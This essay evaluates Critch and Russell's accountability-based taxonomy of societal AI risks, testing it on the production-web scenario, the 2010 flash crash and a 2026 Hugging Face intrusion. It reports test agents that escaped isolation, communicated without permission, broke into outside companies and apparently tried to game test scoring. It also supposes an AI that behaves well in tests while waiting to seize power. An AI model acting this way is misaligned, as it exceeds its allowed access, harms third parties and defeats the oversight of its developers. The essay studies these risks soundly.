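The last five types all depend on what "the creators" expected or wanted. If two companies' systems together cause a harm that only one company foresaw, the question "Did the creators expect it?" has no single answer. Critch and Russell remove such cases at the first question, which is why they call diffusion of responsibility a hedge against gaps in the other five types. This hedge makes the tree exhaustive, as long as anyone who can't decide whether a group is "primarily accountable" answers no.

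But the hedge also covers cases that seem to belong in other categories. For example, two governments' drone fleets could provoke each other into a war. Because no single group built both fleets, a strict reader would have to classify the war as diffuse responsibility, although Critch and Russell discuss such escalation under state weaponization. Classifying each fleet separately avoids the problem, but each label then describes one side's weapons rather than the escalation.

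The first question also differs between the tree, where it is about who created the technology, and the description of the type, which mentions creation or use. In the story about predicting arrests, scientists develop the algorithm and make it freely available. If only creation counts and the scientists are one team, the technology has a unified creator, and the story belongs under "bigger than expected", which includes the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype. If use counts too, responsibility is spread across thousands of employers and police forces.

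The order of the questions causes another problem. A thief might build an AI program to rob one bank and accidentally halt payments across a continent. The thief intended harm but expected no major effect on society, so the second question puts the case in the same type as the friendly chatbot. Professional ethics, one of the remedies for that type, would not restrain a thief. Asking about intent before expected impact would separate the two cases.

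### The charge against Yampolskiy

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classifies the ways an AI system becomes dangerous by stage, before or after deployment, and by cause. It lists four causes: somebody makes the system dangerous on purpose, somebody makes a mistake, something in the environment affects the system, or the system modifies itself. Critch and Russell's summary leaves out self-modification.

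Their criticism that the grid is incomplete because it presumes one shared intention is only partly right. Each of the eight cells describes how a single system went wrong, so harm from several systems that are safe individually has no obvious place. Yampolskiy did write that groups of AIs may become dangerous even if each member is safe, but he put the remark under systems that modify themselves after deployment. That category is an odd fit for a group of simple trading programs, for example. They might fit better under "environment", which he defines as miscellaneous cases related to a system's surroundings, since each program's surroundings include the others. But his examples there are quite different, such as a cosmic ray that flips a bit in a computer's memory.

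The grid may be exhaustive after all if "environment" is broad enough to cover whatever the other categories leave out. Slattery and colleagues adapted it for the AI Risk Repository partly because they considered it comprehensive. A fairer criticism is that the grid had no separate category for harm from interacting systems, so few readers would have thought to look for it. By the 2023 standard, this is a more serious fault than a logical gap.

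### The production web

The main story about diffuse responsibility begins with software that helps managers make decisions. It works so well that companies use it to replace the managers, and later nearly all their other staff. Automated companies negotiate faster and sell more cheaply, so their rivals must automate or close. Most people benefit at first, because goods become cheaper and many laid-off workers get generous severance pay.

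Automated companies in mining, construction, power, freight and manufacturing then begin to trade mainly with one another. Together they can make everything they need, including new factories and robots, without buying anything from a company that employs people. Critch and Russell call this network a "production web". The companies' software learned from imitating business leaders to pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, and auditors can't work out what it is doing. By the time people are sure that the companies are harming them, they depend on the companies for basic needs. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen. People then have to agree on how to shut the web down, which could mean decades of hardship, a war or extinction.

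The mechanism has four steps. People adopt AI while it is helping them. Competition then rewards companies that hand control to AI and do business with other automated companies. Governments can't agree on when to slow down. Once automated companies can rely entirely on each other for supplies and sales, they no longer need people as workers or customers, so they lose the commercial incentive to protect them.

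Even a company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders, who need to breathe, could help use up the oxygen, because each company bears only a small part of the damage it causes. Such a company might be just as fast as its rivals, but if protecting the air raises its costs by 3% and no other company does the same, it loses customers and the air gets worse anyway. This part of the story doesn't require a faulty AI system, and it is the part that makes responsibility diffuse. The rest, in which nobody can tell what the software is pursuing, could happen inside a single company.

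Critch had already told three versions of the story in his 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In one, companies automate managers first, in another they automate engineers first, and in the third the banks automate too. All three end in extinction because the same competition drives them, whoever takes each step. Critch compared this to a group walking to a restaurant, which still gets there even if different people lead at different times or one wanders off. He credited the blogger Scott Alexander with the earlier idea of an "ascended economy", a network of companies that runs without people and comes to disregard their values.

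Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective also came before the taxonomy, and Critch and Russell cite it when they introduce diffuse responsibility. In his post announcing the taxonomy, Critch told readers of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum that many of the ideas would not be new to them.

Critch and Russell therefore didn't discover the risk from interacting systems by using the tree. The claim that the tree "surfaces" this risk is fair in the weaker sense that it can introduce some readers to it. Critch and Russell observe that most research papers on societal and existential risks had concentrated on a single misaligned system, so a reader who knew only those papers would meet a different kind of danger at the tree's first question. No one has yet tested whether the tree would help that reader find further risks.

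### Which remedies follow from the types

| Type | Main measures proposed | Does the type point to them? |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Regulate algorithms as strictly as food and drugs; monitor computing worldwide; create a discipline to study how algorithms affect society | Yes, because auditing one company can't reveal a harm that many cause together |
| Bigger than expected | Professional standards; systems that limit their own impact and allow for the number of copies running | Yes for allowing for copies; the others suit several types |
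| Worse than expected | Better methods of aligning AI with one user, and then with many people | Weakly, because alignment would help with most types |
| Willful indifference | Outside audits, binding industry norms and systems that people can interpret | Yes, because the company already knows about the risk and lacks a reason to act |
| Criminal weaponization | Scramble a program's code so that nobody can remove its safety check | Only if the criminal alters somebody else's system |
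| State weaponization | AI tools for mediation; ways for rivals to share control of powerful systems | Partly, because they address the motives for war but suit other disputes too |

Critch and Russell argue for regulating algorithms by comparing them with food. A diner can't notice a trace of lead in one meal, but years of such meals damage mental health, so regulators test food before anyone can see the harm. Critch and Russell want institutions to watch for a similar build-up in the combined behaviour of many companies' algorithms. This proposal follows from the category, although people could have made it without the tree. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already called for collective norms and institutions, which they said would need a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, ways to monitor them and credible penalties. Critch and Russell add more specific ideas, such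 as requiring companies to keep auditable records of their computing.

Allowing for copies is a more original idea. A chatbot that suggests a walk in Central Park helps one person, but a million copies giving the same advice would overcrowd the park. Critch and Russell therefore want each copy to know roughly how many others are running and to behave more cautiously as the number grows. This measure follows directly from the kind of surprise that defines this type of risk.

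For systems that turn out worse than expected, Critch and Russell propose, among other measures, an assistance game, in which the system is uncertain about what the user wants and learns it from the user's behaviour. Deceiving the user would spoil the information the system learns from, so it has less reason to deceive. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the design can still fail if its assumptions about people are wrong, and that the technology may change what people want. Assistance games predate the tree by years and would be just as relevant to a system with an unexpectedly large impact.

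A developer also can't use these two types to classify its own product in advance. If it knew the product would turn out worse than expected, it would already expect the harm, and releasing the product anyway would be willful indifference. The types can still prompt a useful discussion before release about how a product might spread further than planned, but the developer can't use them to identify which unexpected outcome to prepare for.

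The remedy for criminal weaponization doesn't quite match its category. Critch and Russell imagine a tool that describes photographs, with a check that blocks pictures of people. Scrambling the whole program would stop a criminal from running the tool without the check, although they considered the methods too inefficient for practical use in 2023. Scrambling helps when someone corrupts a harmless product, like the delivery drone, but not when a criminal builds a harmful system from scratch. The drone's original creators didn't intend harm, so the case fits the category only if the person who altered the drone counts as a creator. Yampolskiy's older taxonomy puts systems that are dangerous by design and systems that people corrupt after deployment in separate cells, so it is a better guide to when scrambling would work.

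The proposal for preventing war has a different weakness. Critch and Russell propose a mediation tool as one measure against state weaponization, but such a tool causes harm in another of their stories about systems that turn out worse than expected. In that story, governments adopt AI software to mediate their disputes. The software settles short-term quarrels but makes agreements so complicated that the governments come to depend on it, and wars gradually become more frequent. A government that adopted a mediation tool would therefore need the safeguards for both types of risk.

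### Classifying the 2010 flash crash

In the flash crash of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and, by Critch and Russell's account, wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. The event is within the scope because it harmed the financial system, even though people were later able to reverse the damage. No single group had created all the algorithms, so the chain ends at the first question.

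The classification would be less obvious if an investigator traced the fall to one firm's large automated sale. That firm might then seem primarily accountable, which would move the crash to "bigger than expected". Diffuse responsibility would still be the more useful label, because restraining that firm wouldn't stop the other algorithms from reacting the same way to the next large sale. A safeguard would have to work across the whole market, and this label directs attention to someone who can watch or pause it.

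### Classifying the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, is based on six days its investigators spent working at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated were communicating with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, but METR took no payment and says the report notes any removal important to its conclusions.

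This incident does not appear to meet the societal-scale condition, because the reported harm fell on a few companies. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets, but it was still checking whether the intruders had reached customers' or partners' data. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had also reached a second company, Modal Labs.

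The incident could have been much larger, because developers around the world use models from Hugging Face and tampering with popular ones might have affected many other products. Critch and Russell refer to "risks" in their title but to "harm" in their scope condition. A reviewer could therefore include the incident as a near miss when counting risks, but would exclude it when counting harm.

If the reviewer includes it, the first question is easy to answer, because OpenAI created the models and ran the tests. The answers to the remaining questions depend on what OpenAI expected.

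| What OpenAI expected | Type | Evidence for this reading |
|---|---|---|
| The tests would affect nobody outside | Bigger than expected | OpenAI had tested the barrier around the agents, and the model mainly responsible was for internal use |
| The models would have a major impact, but no substantial risk | Worse than expected | OpenAI ran the tests to decide on safeguards for models it would release |
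| The models posed a substantial risk | Willful indifference | OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards, and one of its teams had seen warning signs in late May |

Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so the company is describing its own expectations. OpenAI acknowledges that a team saw agents communicating and using the internet without permission weeks before the attack, and that the leaders who responded to a related problem in early July didn't grasp how significant this was. SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes a critic, Hutchins, who calls OpenAI "completely reckless" for reducing the models' guardrails, isolating the models badly and monitoring them too little.

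"Bigger than expected" fits the published evidence best, since it explicitly includes leaks from a laboratory. That would change if documents showed that the people in charge had understood the warnings and accepted the risk. The case is hard to classify partly because the questions are about what the creators expected, not what they should have expected, so negligence has no category of its own. The questions also treat a company as having one expectation, although an engineer and an executive may know different things.

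None of the three labels covers the agents' cooperation, though METR found that the agents achieved things together that they couldn't have achieved alone. If several companies had built them, the incident would belong under diffuse responsibility, the only type with interaction between systems as a central theme. Because one company built them all, the tree has no category for the cooperation that made the incident unusual. The AI Risk Repository's subdomain for multi-agent risks would cover it no matter who built the agents.

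This gap affects the choice of safeguards. Making copies aware of one another, as proposed, requires at least some communication between them. Unauthorised communication was a large part of the problem in July 2026, so the copies would need a channel that people control, which Critch and Russell mention as an option. OpenAI's response includes stricter isolation, more monitoring and training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. The reason for that training is clear only to someone who knows that the agents influenced one another.

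A simple repair is to ask, for every type, whether the harm depended on several AI systems influencing one another. The flash crash would then be classed as diffuse responsibility with interaction, and the Hugging Face intrusion as "bigger than expected" with interaction. This doubles the number of categories to 12, but it keeps the information about accountability and points to similar safeguards for similar interactions.

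### Objections to sorting by accountability

Critch and Russell ask what the creators intended, but never what the AI system is trying to do. Their tree has no equivalent of the "AI itself" category in Critch's later taxonomy of omnicides, or of Yampolskiy's self-modifying systems. An AI that behaves well in tests while waiting to seize power would probably go under "worse than expected", the same type as the email assistant. A defence of this omission is that people can regulate, fine or persuade a developer but not a model, and that a model's aims are hard to establish. Critch and Russell also discuss deception and self-preservation in their section on "worse than expected" risks.

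This defence works for deciding who has a duty to act, but not what they should do. In the Hugging Face case, METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. It now trains models to stop or ask for help when a task seems impossible. Someone who knew only what OpenAI expected would not have thought of that remedy, because it follows from what the agents were pursuing.

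Another complaint is that the tree gives no likelihoods, so a government can't use it to decide whether to spend more on stopping criminals or careless companies. That is true of most taxonomies. Uuk and colleagues list their 13 categories alphabetically because the importance of each may vary with context and time. Someone can estimate the probabilities later, and if the set of types is exhaustive, the estimates will cover every harm. But probabilities are hard to estimate for types that depend on what developers expected. If developers become more pessimistic, some harms will move from "worse than expected" to "willful indifference" even if the number of harms stays the same.

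Uuk and colleagues also say that the 2023 taxonomy differs from theirs because it focuses on "relevant stakeholders rather than categories of risks". This is a fair description of its emphasis, and the difference matters to anyone who works on one kind of harm. An environmental regulator would find the production web under "environment" in a taxonomy of harms, but would have no reason to look under diffuse responsibility. The production web would also fit under "control", "economy", "power" and "irreversible change" in the taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues, but these labels don't show that preventing it would take more than one company. A reviewer can use both taxonomies by recording a type of accountability and a kind of harm for each risk, which gives 78 combinations from the six types and 13 categories. The flash crash would come under diffuse responsibility and "economy", so a financial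 regulator would know both that it should act and that dealing with one firm won't be enough.

### The verdict, test by test

| Test | Verdict | Most useful change |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and dividing question | Good: accountability suits lawmakers, regulators and courts | Say whether people who alter or deploy a system count as creators |
| Completeness | Passes, with the help of a very broad first type | Say how to treat harms with several deliberate creators, such as wars |
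| Use by other people | Untested by its authors; one incident can fit three types | Ask what a careful developer should have expected |
| Discovery | Not shown: it drew attention to interacting systems, which others had already described | Record the earliest known description of each risk |
| Intervention | Strong for diffuse responsibility and willful indifference, mixed for the rest | Ask in every case whether several AI systems interacted |

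Critch and Russell's taxonomy is moderately useful by their own standard, more for choosing safety measures than for finding risks. Its best categories each rule out a remedy that might otherwise seem sufficient. Auditing one company won't prevent a harm that many companies cause together, and warning a company won't help if it already knows about the risk and profits from ignoring it.
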